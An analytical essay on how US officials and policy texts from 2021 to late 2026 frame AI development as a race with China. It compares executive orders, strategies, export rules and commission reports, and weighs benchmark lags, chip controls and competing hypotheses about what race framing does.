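# How US policymakers frame the AI race with China, and what that framing signals

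## Background: the AI contest between the United States and China

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and American officials of both parties commonly describe them as being in a race, in presidential orders, defence strategies, export rules, bills and speeches. They usually say that one country will win, that the prize is very large, and that the winner must be America. Race framing is the general name for describing AI development as a contest between states that one of them will win.

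The United States and China are real rivals in AI. Both governments regard AI as critical to their economic and military strength, according to AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), and they quarrel over access to chips, regulation and the alleged copying of American models. Analysts disagree about whether calling the rivalry a race makes it more dangerous or helps the United States manage it.

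### Where the contest stands in late 2026

American companies have the strongest models. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the San Francisco company Anthropic, led the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a common scale for comparing models released at different times, with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 337. Kimi is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, inspect and modify its core files, and no open-weight model scored higher. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used such scores to measure how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same level. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the answer was 93 days.

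China's measured lag behind the United States in AI depends on the date chosen. The lag was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 23 October, when the model first became available, Artificial Analysis had scored it at 55, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The next American release then moved the frontier again.

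Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said in 2025 that China was probably three to six months behind. In 2026 the Commerce Department placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility of a nine-month lag. The estimates differ partly because of the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are kept private. Developers can tune a model to public test questions, so the larger figure is probably more accurate.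 Raschka's comparison also covers only publicly released models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Officials can therefore find a figure to support them whether they want to call the two countries nearly even or the American lead comfortable.

The two industries are also structured differently. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. Holding back one Chinese company would have little effect on the field.

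### Why chips matter

Developers need enormous amounts of compute, or processing power, to train and run the most capable AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips. OpenAI needed about 25,000 graphics processors to train GPT-4, its 2023 model, and the number could reach millions by 2030, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's supply of advanced chips through export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. CSIS argues that the real target of these controls is advanced AI, and that analysts misread them when they treat them as semiconductor policy.

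The American lead is far larger in hardware than in models. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei. It also cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States. From these figures alone, one would expect Chinese laboratories to trail by much more than a few months.

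One reason they do not is that they have never had to rely only on Chinese chips. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia, as Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI point out, and Chinese developers have also rented American compute in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of December 2026, counts all the compute Chinese firms can reach, which makes the gap smaller. Rhodium expects the compute installed in the United States to peak at seven times the Chinese total in 2027 if President Trump takes a transactional line with Beijing, and to be twelve times the Chinese total that year if Washington enforces its controls strictly.

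The United States also leads in AI investment. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that the largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 per cent of the country's economic output. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese investors, plans to spend just over $53 billion across three years, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025, but Carnegie calls that lead fragile because power grids, permits and political opposition slow new construction.

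### Who writes the texts, and whom they bind

Most official framing of AI as a race comes from five bodies. Their publications range from laws that can carry prison sentences to nonbinding advice to Congress.

| Body | Kind of text | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Executive orders | Federal agencies, until a president revokes the order or a court blocks it |
| White House | Strategies, action plans, fact sheets, speeches | Nobody directly, though agencies take their priorities from them |
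| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department | Export rules | Companies and individuals, often foreign ones too, on pain of fines or prison |
| Pentagon | Strategies, directives, memoranda | Directives and orders bind the armed forces and the department's staff; contract terms can extend them to suppliers |
| Congress | Statutes | Everyone under US jurisdiction, the president included |
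| Congress | Bills, hearings, committee reports | Nobody outside Congress |
| US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Annual report to Congress | Nobody |

Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. Its reports can be blunt partly because its members do not have to carry out their recommendations. BIS rules are mostly definitions, thresholds and licence conditions, and they change what companies may do the day they take effect. Readers who judge American policy by its most quotable sentences will therefore give more weight to the texts with the least legal force.

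### Frontier AI, AGI and two meanings of superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as capable people. Researchers and AI companies normally use "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people.

Since the autumn of 2026, "superintelligence" has had a second meaning in Washington. On 29 September, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers all AI, including ordinary office software. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. More than two months later, Giella (2026),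 in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI". An American promise to lead the world in super intelligence may therefore only be a promise to lead in AI, but a foreign reader who knows only the researchers' sense of the term could read it as an announcement that Washington is racing to build machines more intelligent than people.

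That possible misreading concerns signals, which are statements or actions that change what others believe about a state's intentions or resolve. Framing is the choice of which features of a situation to emphasize and which to leave out. The framing of a statement does not determine how much it signals. A warlike speech signals nothing if nobody in Beijing believes it, and a dryly worded licensing rule can greatly change what Chinese leaders believe about US intentions.

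### Four things a race may be for

Officials seldom say what a country would gain by winning the AI race. Holland Michel (2023), in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, reviewed national AI strategies, bills and commentary for the London think tank Chatham House. He found a common assumption that a state must develop and deploy AI more widely and more quickly than its rivals to succeed in international power competition. He objected that racing could get in the way of adopting AI for the common good. The paper also called AI inherently limited to imitating narrow facets of intelligence, a judgement that later models have made outdated, but his objection does not depend on it. The assumption he identified also does not distinguish building AI from using it, though a country can be good at one and poor at the other. In June 2026, three analysts discussed a related doubt in the Brookings podcast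 episode *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, which was about how far the two countries' AI strategies differ.

One possible prize is the first AGI. This is a capability race, a contest to build the strongest model first, and it is the only one of the four that might have a finish line. People disagree about whether it does. Rhodium traces the disagreement to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. In its full form, which no laboratory has yet reached, models would build their successors without human help. If that gives the front-runner a lead nobody can close, arriving three months early could decide the race. If the effects come gradually, the runner-up gets most of the same benefits a little later.

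To gain a military advantage from AI, armed forces have to buy it, test it, train people on it and trust it in combat, and a better model helps with only some of that. Cyber operations are the most likely exception, because a more capable model can increase a country's power fairly directly. The American lead in cyber capabilities has also looked wide. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by British and American government institutes, which included a benchmark of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The same model was only 95 days behind at its release on Raschka's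 general measure.

A third contest is over which country can use AI more widely and productively in its own factories, offices and laboratories. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that the United States could do well here even without better models. It forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones during 2025, which proved too early on most of the measures above, but argued that America's much larger stock of chips would matter more. Chips are not the only factor, however. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) took the August 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing as a sign that the contest was moving from benchmark scores to robotics and manufacturing.

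The United States and China also compete in foreign markets over whose chips, cloud services and models the rest of the world builds on. The military, domestic and foreign contests are all adoption races, in which the aim is to spread AI rather than to invent the best version of it.

The United States has the best AI model overall and leads in hardware sales, but it trails China in open-weight models, which users can download, run, and adapt themselves. A company in Jakarta or Nairobi that wants its own copy of a model cannot download Claude. The strongest model it could download in early December 2026 was China's Kimi, which scored 337. The best American alternative, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was about three months further behind. The company may well run the Chinese model on American hardware. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that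 the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread.

Much of the American debate about China policy is about which of these races matters. Rhodium describes two camps. Anthropic and many China hawks believe that the United States has a short window before full self-improvement, and want tighter controls to protect the country's compute lead. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, and others in the industry see self-improvement as one more step in ordinary development, and would rather keep China dependent on American chips than push it to make its own. Both camps want America to win, but the first is focused on building the first AGI and the second on the market, so they disagree about whether selling chips to China helps or hurts the United States.

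### Two hypotheses about what the framing does

The pessimistic hypothesis is that race framing speeds up development and reduces caution. If officials believe that the winner takes a lasting lead, they see any delay, including one caused by a safety test or a new regulation, as helping their rival. Chinese leaders, hearing that America means to dominate, have reason to hurry too, and American officials then point to Chinese haste as proof that they were right. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both can end up in a race even if neither wants one.

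Under the optimistic hypothesis, the same language has nearly the opposite effect. Firm language backed by money and rules may persuade Beijing that trying to overtake the United States would fail or cost too much. It may persuade allies that Washington will maintain its policy, so that they join its controls and buy its technology. It may also preserve a lead that developers can use for testing. A developer eight months ahead can spend three months testing a model and still be in front. In the version that Rhodium attributes to Anthropic and the hawks, if full self-improvement is dangerous enough to call for speed limits, the United States can slow down only if China does too.

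The two hypotheses can both be partly true, since the same framing might speed up development and also widen the lead. The optimistic case then depends largely on how large the lead is and whether anyone uses it for caution. A three-month pause for testing would fit within an eight-month lead, but it would be longer than the 64 days that separated Kimi K3.1 Pro from the frontier at its release.

### Why cause is hard to establish

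Race framing and real rivalry increase together. When the Chinese company DeepSeek gained wide public attention in early 2025, it wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares, according to Gul. A shock of that kind gives politicians a reason to talk about a race and gives companies a reason to spend more, whether or not the politicians talk. If the speeches come before the spending, an observer may conclude that they caused it, even though DeepSeek prompted both. American companies also compete with each other. Microsoft and Alphabet would be building data centres even without competition from China, though perhaps fewer of them.

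Companies that want lighter regulation, a subsidy, or a ban on a competitor's product also have good reason to promote the race framing to officials. Holland Michel argued that the standard assumptions of AI policy tend to serve a narrow but powerful set of interests. If a company gets the policy it wanted, its lobbying may have produced both the policy and the officials' talk of a race, and that talk may have had very little effect by itself.

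Policies are also hard to interpret because they can be aimed at several audiences at once. In November 2026, days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, BIS issued a rule that stopped Chinese developers from renting American compute in overseas data centres. The rule came shortly after a lost midterm election and a scandal over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China. It may have been meant to put pressure on Xi, to answer critics at home, or simply to close a loophole that officials had long wanted to close, and its wording is consistent with all three. Its effect as a signal depends on how Chinese officials interpreted it, whatever its intended purpose.

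The most useful evidence comes from cases where either the language or the rivalry changes without the other. An experimenter can give two groups the same facts and call the situation a race for only one of them. This isolates the effect of the word, but it measures opinions instead of policy. Governments sometimes provide a rougher test, when a president softens his tone without changing the export rules, or loosens the rules while still promising to win.

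## What US documents said up to January 2025

Five texts from 2021 to 2024 contain most of the language about AI and China that the second Trump administration inherited in January 2025. The people who wrote them had different jobs and powers, so to compare the texts fairly, this section looks at the same five points in each: its goal, its description of China, its position on safety, its promises to allies, and its offers to Beijing.

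The earliest document is *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the chapter of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's March 2021 final report that sets out how to compete with China. Congress created the commission, a temporary advisory body, through a 2018 defence bill, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it (The Washington Times, 2021). In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the administration's technology policy to a conference (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). The White House's *National Security Strategy* (2022) followed a month later and covered all of foreign policy. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was narrower but had more force, because Biden used it to give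 federal agencies orders with deadlines. The last document, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), is a chapter of that body's annual report to Congress.

| Text | Goal | China | Safety | Allies | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, March 2021 | Win the AI competition | An AI peer that could overtake America within a decade | Strategy chapter stresses American values, with no testing plan | A coalition for democratic norms and stronger supply chains | A regular high-level dialogue on technology |
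| Sullivan, September 2022 | The largest possible lead in foundational technologies such as advanced chips | A competitor with nearly limitless resources | Nothing specific to AI | Joint work on standards, telecoms and defence technology | Nothing |
| White House strategy, October 2022 | A lasting competitive edge over China | The only rival with the intent and, increasingly, the power to reshape the international order | "Trustworthy" AI, as one topic for talks with the EU | A shared industrial base | Crisis communications and eventual arms control, with nothing specific to AI |
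| White House memorandum, October 2024 | Lead the world in safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Not named in the public text | A detailed testing programme | Joint development of AI with selected allies | Nothing direct |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, November 2024 | Race to AGI and acquire it | Advancing rapidly, but with "mixed success" in AI | Nothing in the AGI recommendation | Nothing in the AGI recommendation | Nothing in the AGI recommendation |

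### From staying ahead to reaching AGI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence told the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it", but did not define winning. Most of its advice was about organisation, including a White House technology council under the vice-president and a national technology strategy. The commissioners complained that the government championed AI leadership in speeches and memoranda but spent little on it. Federal research and development spending had fallen to 0.7 per cent of economic output in 2018, from a peak above 2 per cent. The commission's main audience was therefore in Washington. China was its reason for urgency, as the commissioners wrote that China was closing the gap quickly and had a reasonable chance of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation within ten years.

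Sullivan (2021) spoke of "systemic rivalry" at the same commission's conference that July, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He described the danger mostly as what rivals might do with technology, such as mass surveillance, automated disinformation and coercive control of supply chains. Fourteen months later, he turned to the size of the American lead. He said that in certain key technologies, Washington had followed a "sliding scale" that required staying only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

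Sullivan applied that phrase to foundational technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips, and not to AI directly. He mentioned AI elsewhere in the speech, in a list of important fields that also included biotechnology and clean energy. The phrase is connected to AI through the chips, which BIS placed under strict export controls three weeks later.

The new standard matters because it has no upper limit. A country that only wants to stay two generations ahead can tolerate a rival's progress as long as its own continues, but one that wants the largest possible lead gains from every setback its rival suffers, and the rival cannot satisfy it by holding back a little. Sullivan also said technology controls had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and he praised those controls as a model for how to "impose costs on adversaries". A Chinese official could reasonably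 have concluded that the United States now saw export controls as a way to harm rivals as well as to protect itself.

The White House strategy of October 2022 was milder. It mentioned AI only in lists, next to quantum computing, biotechnology and clean energy. Biden's foreword said America had everything it needed to "win the competition for the 21st century", but that competition was for influence over the international order, and AI was one means among many. Officials soon became more specific. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told a defence forum that America led the world in AI and was a couple of years ahead of China. "We cannot let them catch up," she added, in remarks the Atlantic Council quotes.

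By October 2024, keeping the lead in AI had become a policy of its own. Brainard (2024) explained in *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* that the administration considered leadership in the most advanced models vital to national security. The memorandum described a race to use AI as well as to develop it. The White House warned that competitors were working hard to catch up in development, and that the government would lose ground if it did not use AI itself with "responsible speed". It did not describe an end point for the contest. Having the best model would not be enough, because the White House wrote that America would also measure its success by its leadership in setting international norms.

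A month later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission named a finish line, which was AGI.

The apparent escalation across these documents is weak evidence of a trend, because there are only five of them, by different kinds of author. Advisers can be blunter than a president, who has to get agencies to agree on the wording. The fairest comparison is between the two White House documents, written two years apart under the same president. In that time AI went from an item in a list to the subject of a memorandum of nearly 40 pages, according to CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. But the memorandum is less direct about the rival, referring in its public text only to "competitors" and "strategic competitors", whereas the 2022 strategy has a section on China. The memorandum also has a classified annex on countering adversaries' use of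 AI, so the published wording may not show how officials discussed China privately.

### Safety, allies and Beijing

Of the five texts, only the memorandum has a substantial plan for AI safety. The White House told the AI Safety Institute, then the government's main contact for testing commercial models, to seek early access to at least two frontier models within 180 days. The institute was to check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models with these capabilities. The White House also told the National Security Agency to build classified tests for cyber threats and the Department of Energy to build them for nuclear and radiological threats.

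The memorandum presented these tests as part of the competition. It argued that the United States had historically led in standards as well as inventions, and that testing would be essential to preserving its lead in AI. This is some evidence against the hypothesis that officials who think in terms of a race will neglect caution, but it is limited. The tests of commercial models were voluntary for the companies. Biden also signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024, 88 days before he left office on 20 January 2025. The deadlines for all these tests were at least 120 days after the signing, so his successor would have to carry out the programme.

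Throughout the period, US documents gave more attention to allies than to safety. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted to help allies depend less on Chinese digital technology. Sullivan made alliances one of four pillars of technology policy and listed projects with Europe, Japan, India, South Korea and Israel. The White House promised in its strategy to "anchor an allied techno-industrial base", and two years later it ordered the Pentagon to study which countries could develop and use AI jointly with the United States. That order covered only "select" allies and partners. In January 2025 the same administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which gave different groups of countries different levels of access to American chips.

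Beijing was offered much less. The most specific offer, which is also the oldest, came in 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed regular high-level talks with China on AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. The two governments would use the talks to look for joint projects on problems such as climate change and disaster relief, and to raise concerns about particular uses of technology. The commission opposed cutting all research and commercial ties and preferred "targeted disentanglement", which meant separating the two countries only in sectors where dependence or technology transfer threatened national security.

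The 2022 strategy included broader reassurances to China, but none concerned AI. The White House wrote that it did not seek a new Cold War, that the two countries could coexist peacefully, and that it wanted better crisis communications and eventually formal arms control. The nearest equivalent in the 2024 memorandum is an instruction to the State Department to include "guidance on engaging with competitors" in a strategy for international AI rules.

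US diplomacy with China went further than these documents show. Three weeks after signing the memorandum, Biden agreed with Xi Jinping in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But none of the five texts contains a promise to slow American AI development if China did the same, and that promise would matter most to a government afraid of losing a race.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

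The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In 2022 Sullivan boasted that the $52 billion in the CHIPS Act, a law to subsidise semiconductor production, exceeded the project's inflation-adjusted cost. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission used the project as a model in its first recommendation, which was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

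Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign broad, multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a federal system that moves defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. The proposal did not specify who would control the resulting AI, or how.

The idea got attention partly because it came from a commission that was well respected in Washington, according to *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a Hyperdimensional newsletter article from that week. The article found little else of note in the commission's long report. Commissioners were still promoting the idea in early 2025, when two of them discussed it with Axios for *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025).

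The evidence in the commission's technology chapter is about Chinese ambition in AI generally. When Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best Go player in 2017, Chinese commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". Two months later Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The chapter cites an estimate that state-led investment in Chinese semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014, and reports the announcement of a further $47.5 billion fund. It also includes Huawei's claim that its Ascend 910B chip could reach up to 80 per cent of the Nvidia A100's performance when training language models.

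These are serious efforts, but other findings in the same chapter weaken the case for urgency. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that the United States led in models, total compute and, together with its partners, advanced chips. It cited an estimate that Chinese manufacturers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. It called the two countries "neck-and-neck" across emerging technologies as a whole, in good part because of China's strength in batteries and electric vehicles.

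Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, went further than the report and told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely challenged him the same day in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Lovely searched the 793-page report and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the recommendations. He also argued that China's 2017 plan reads like ordinary industrial policy. The plan's target was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which he estimated at about $190 billion in 2024 money. One commercial forecast was already $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States.

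Lovely also found technical mistakes. The report referred to a nonexistent product, "ChatGPT-3", and described OpenAI as a model. Its definition of AGI was a bigger problem. It first defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, then required them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These thresholds are very different, and a government that wanted to fund a race to AGI would need to know which one marked the finish.

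The criticism establishes that the commission did not show that China was racing to AGI, but, as Lovely acknowledged, it does not rule out that China was. The 2017 plan is also poor evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in 2024, because it predates large language models in anything like their present form. More recent evidence supports Lovely's argument, however. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judged that China still did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, in the researchers' sense of the word.

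Helberg also told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the passage. On that view, the US should move quickly whatever China intends, even if no other country is racing it.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern answered this kind of argument in a comment that Obsolete reprinted. If America reached AGI a year or two before China, Gwern argued, other governments would know that it was possible, could copy or steal much of the method, and would have every reason to start crash programmes of their own. Washington could spend its lead sabotaging Chinese laboratories, selling China access, or enjoying faster growth until rivals caught up, but Gwern thought that advocates of racing had not chosen among these. The objection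 would be weaker if recursive self-improvement made a year's lead permanent, but the commission did not argue that it would.

### What both parties shared

Politicians in both parties accepted that America should lead in AI, that China was the main rival, and that Washington should keep its most sensitive technology out of Chinese hands. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence during Trump's first term, and the commission reported under Biden. In 2022, the White House wrote that competing with major autocracies had broad bipartisan support at home. Axios still found a "broad bipartisan appetite to outcompete China" in February 2025, after Trump had returned to office.

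US policymakers disagreed about what leadership in AI required. The Biden White House wanted safety tests and treated the immigration of AI experts as a national security priority. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had criticised recent limits on skilled-worker visas, many of them imposed during Trump's first term. Axios reported that by early 2025 neither the new administration nor Congress intended to regulate the AI industry much.

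Both administrations described AI as a competition with China, so the framing alone cannot explain why one ordered safety tests and the other preferred light regulation. This makes the framing's effect harder to measure.

### Counting the rhetoric

Researchers tend to select striking documents, which can give a misleading picture, so a count across a large body of text is a useful check. In *Mainframes* (2020), Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analysed more than 4,000 English-language articles spanning seven years. The number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell.

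Both results can be true because coverage of AI was growing fast. If 100 of 500 articles use a frame one year and 200 of 2,000 use it a few years later, the count has doubled while the share has dropped from 20 to 10 per cent. The study predates all five documents in the table and measured published articles, not government policy.

*Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, by Stefka Schmid and colleagues, proposes "geopolitical innovation race" as a better description of AI development than "arms race". Most of the official texts above fit the proposed term well because they treat economic strength and military power as parts of the same contest. The Manhattan Project recommendation is closer to an arms race. Coding all five texts under a single "competition" category would hide that difference.

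Counting how often a frame appears can show whether it is becoming more common and whether one institution uses it more than another, but it is much worse at showing how much a phrase matters. A search for "China" in the public text of the 2024 memorandum would find nothing, although most readers in Beijing must have understood that "strategic competitors" referred to China. A search for "AGI" in the commission's 793 pages would find only a few mentions, but they include the sentence that made the report famous. A simple keyword search would also count the White House's statement that it did not want a "new Cold War" as Cold War rhetoric.

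## What US documents have said since January 2025

Donald Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the first AI order of his second term, on 23 January 2025, three days after taking office. The order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan for achieving this. It also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's main AI order of 2023, which Trump had already revoked, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy.

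The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, with the words "Winning the Race" above the title (The White House, 2025). In June 2026 Trump issued an order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). None of the three texts contains an offer to Beijing, and only the Action Plan deals with allies.

| Text | Goal | China | Safety | Allies | Beijing |
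|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, January 2025 | Keep and extend global AI dominance | Not named | Nothing, apart from the review of Biden's measures | Nothing | Nothing |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Win a race for global dominance | A rival in energy and technical standards; often just "adversaries" | Tests for national security risks, research on how models work, screening of DNA orders | American technology for those who join an alliance, penalties for those who undercut US controls | Nothing |
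| Executive order, June 2026 | Stronger cyber defences and global AI dominance | Not named | Voluntary government access to the most capable models before release | Nothing | Nothing |

### Leadership and dominance

The Biden White House usually wrote about American "leadership" in AI. Trump's officials use that word too, but they pair it with "dominance". A leader can have willing followers who also do well, while a dominant country gets its way whether or not others agree. Talk of dominance therefore gives other governments more reason to wonder what an American victory would leave for them.

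The January 2025 order uses "dominance" only once, in the policy clause, but Trump told officials to judge all of Biden's measures against that clause. "Leadership" is in the title and appears twice more in the opening section, so a simple keyword count would make the order look like a text about leadership.

Later texts mix "leadership" and "dominance" freely. In his order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump treated leadership as a means to dominance, writing that leadership in AI would promote American security and "dominance across many domains". He began the June 2026 order by stating that the United States continued to lead the world, and referred to "global AI dominance" a paragraph later. In a fact sheet on that order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026),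 the White House wrote of a country that "continues to dominate globally". Yet when the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, summarised the same order in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it described the aim as "maintaining American leadership in AI". At least some careful readers in Washington take the words to mean the same thing.

The Trump administration also uses "dominance" for subjects other than AI and China. In February 2025, for instance, Trump created a National Energy Dominance Council. Readers who follow American politics closely may therefore discount the word as the administration's usual rhetoric, but those who first see it in a text about a race against global rivals probably will not.

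### What the Action Plan asks for

Three officials signed the Action Plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks; and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. In the press release *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (The White House, 2025), Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable". The plan's three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

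The first part of America's AI Action Plan is largely about removing rules and getting Americans to use AI. The plan says America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world, but it identifies slow adoption in large, established organisations, such as hospitals, as the bottleneck. It calls for a "try-first" culture, with special zones where companies could test AI tools quickly in return for sharing the results. It also calls for every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model to have access to one. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are asked to compare regularly how widely American and rival security services use AI, and to adjust their own programmes in response.

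The infrastructure section of America's AI Action Plan is mainly about electricity. The plan says American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, one of the few points on which it describes China as ahead. It proposes exempting data centres from some environmental reviews, speeding up permits, and opening federal land for construction. It also calls for keeping adversaries' equipment out of the power and telecommunications systems that AI depends on.

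In the third part, the White House proposed exporting the "full AI technology stack", meaning chips, models, software, applications and standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance", while keeping advanced compute from adversaries. To restrict access, it suggested using features on the chips to check which country they were in, and placing controls on the components of chipmaking machines as well as on the complete machines. It said that if allies sold China what American companies could not, Washington should punish them with secondary tariffs or with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

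The White House said fairly clearly what the winner would get. "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards," it wrote, and would gain broad economic and military benefits. That describes an adoption race, which a country could win without having the most capable model. It compared the contest with the space race, but the Moon landing gave that race a clear end that everyone could see, while a country's share of the world's AI ecosystem can rise and fall indefinitely.

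### How much the policies changed

The biggest change after January 2025 was in regulation. Biden's 2023 order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it and ordered a search for rules to remove. The Action Plan extended the search to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition agency, and called for a review of its existing investigations and orders for legal theories that might burden AI companies. The White House justified this partly by citing the race, writing that the private sector had to be free of red tape for America to keep its global lead.

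Policy towards international institutions changed too. In 2024 the Biden White House had counted leadership in setting international norms as one measure of success. The Action Plan complained that the United Nations, the G7, the OECD and other bodies had produced too many burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had influenced some of the work on standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It still called for America to argue its case in these bodies, but it expected standards to follow mostly from sales, and it preferred agreeing export controls with small groups of countries to relying on treaty organisations. The change of wording from "leadership" to "dominance" matches a change of policy most closely here, because dominance through market share depends on other countries buying American technology rather than on their governments agreeing to norms.

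The US aim of denying technology to China changed less than the language used to describe it. Jake Sullivan had already called in 2022 for "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies, a goal that has no upper limit and is therefore hard to distinguish from dominance. The Action Plan's proposals to track chips and control components would have extended the system of controls that Biden's officials built.

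The plan was also more cautious about AI risk than its title suggests. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), on keeping AI systems under control, and on resistance to attack. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, was to work with developers to test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The reasoning was competitive, as it had been under Biden. The plan argued that because America was ahead, dangers in American models were a preview of what adversaries would soon possess.

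In one proposal stricter than voluntary testing, the White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen both the sequences and the customers. It wanted this requirement enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". Screening would make it harder for someone with an AI-generated design for a pathogen to obtain the material to make it. The burden would fall on biology suppliers and laboratories, and like the plan's other precautions, the requirement would not slow AI model development.

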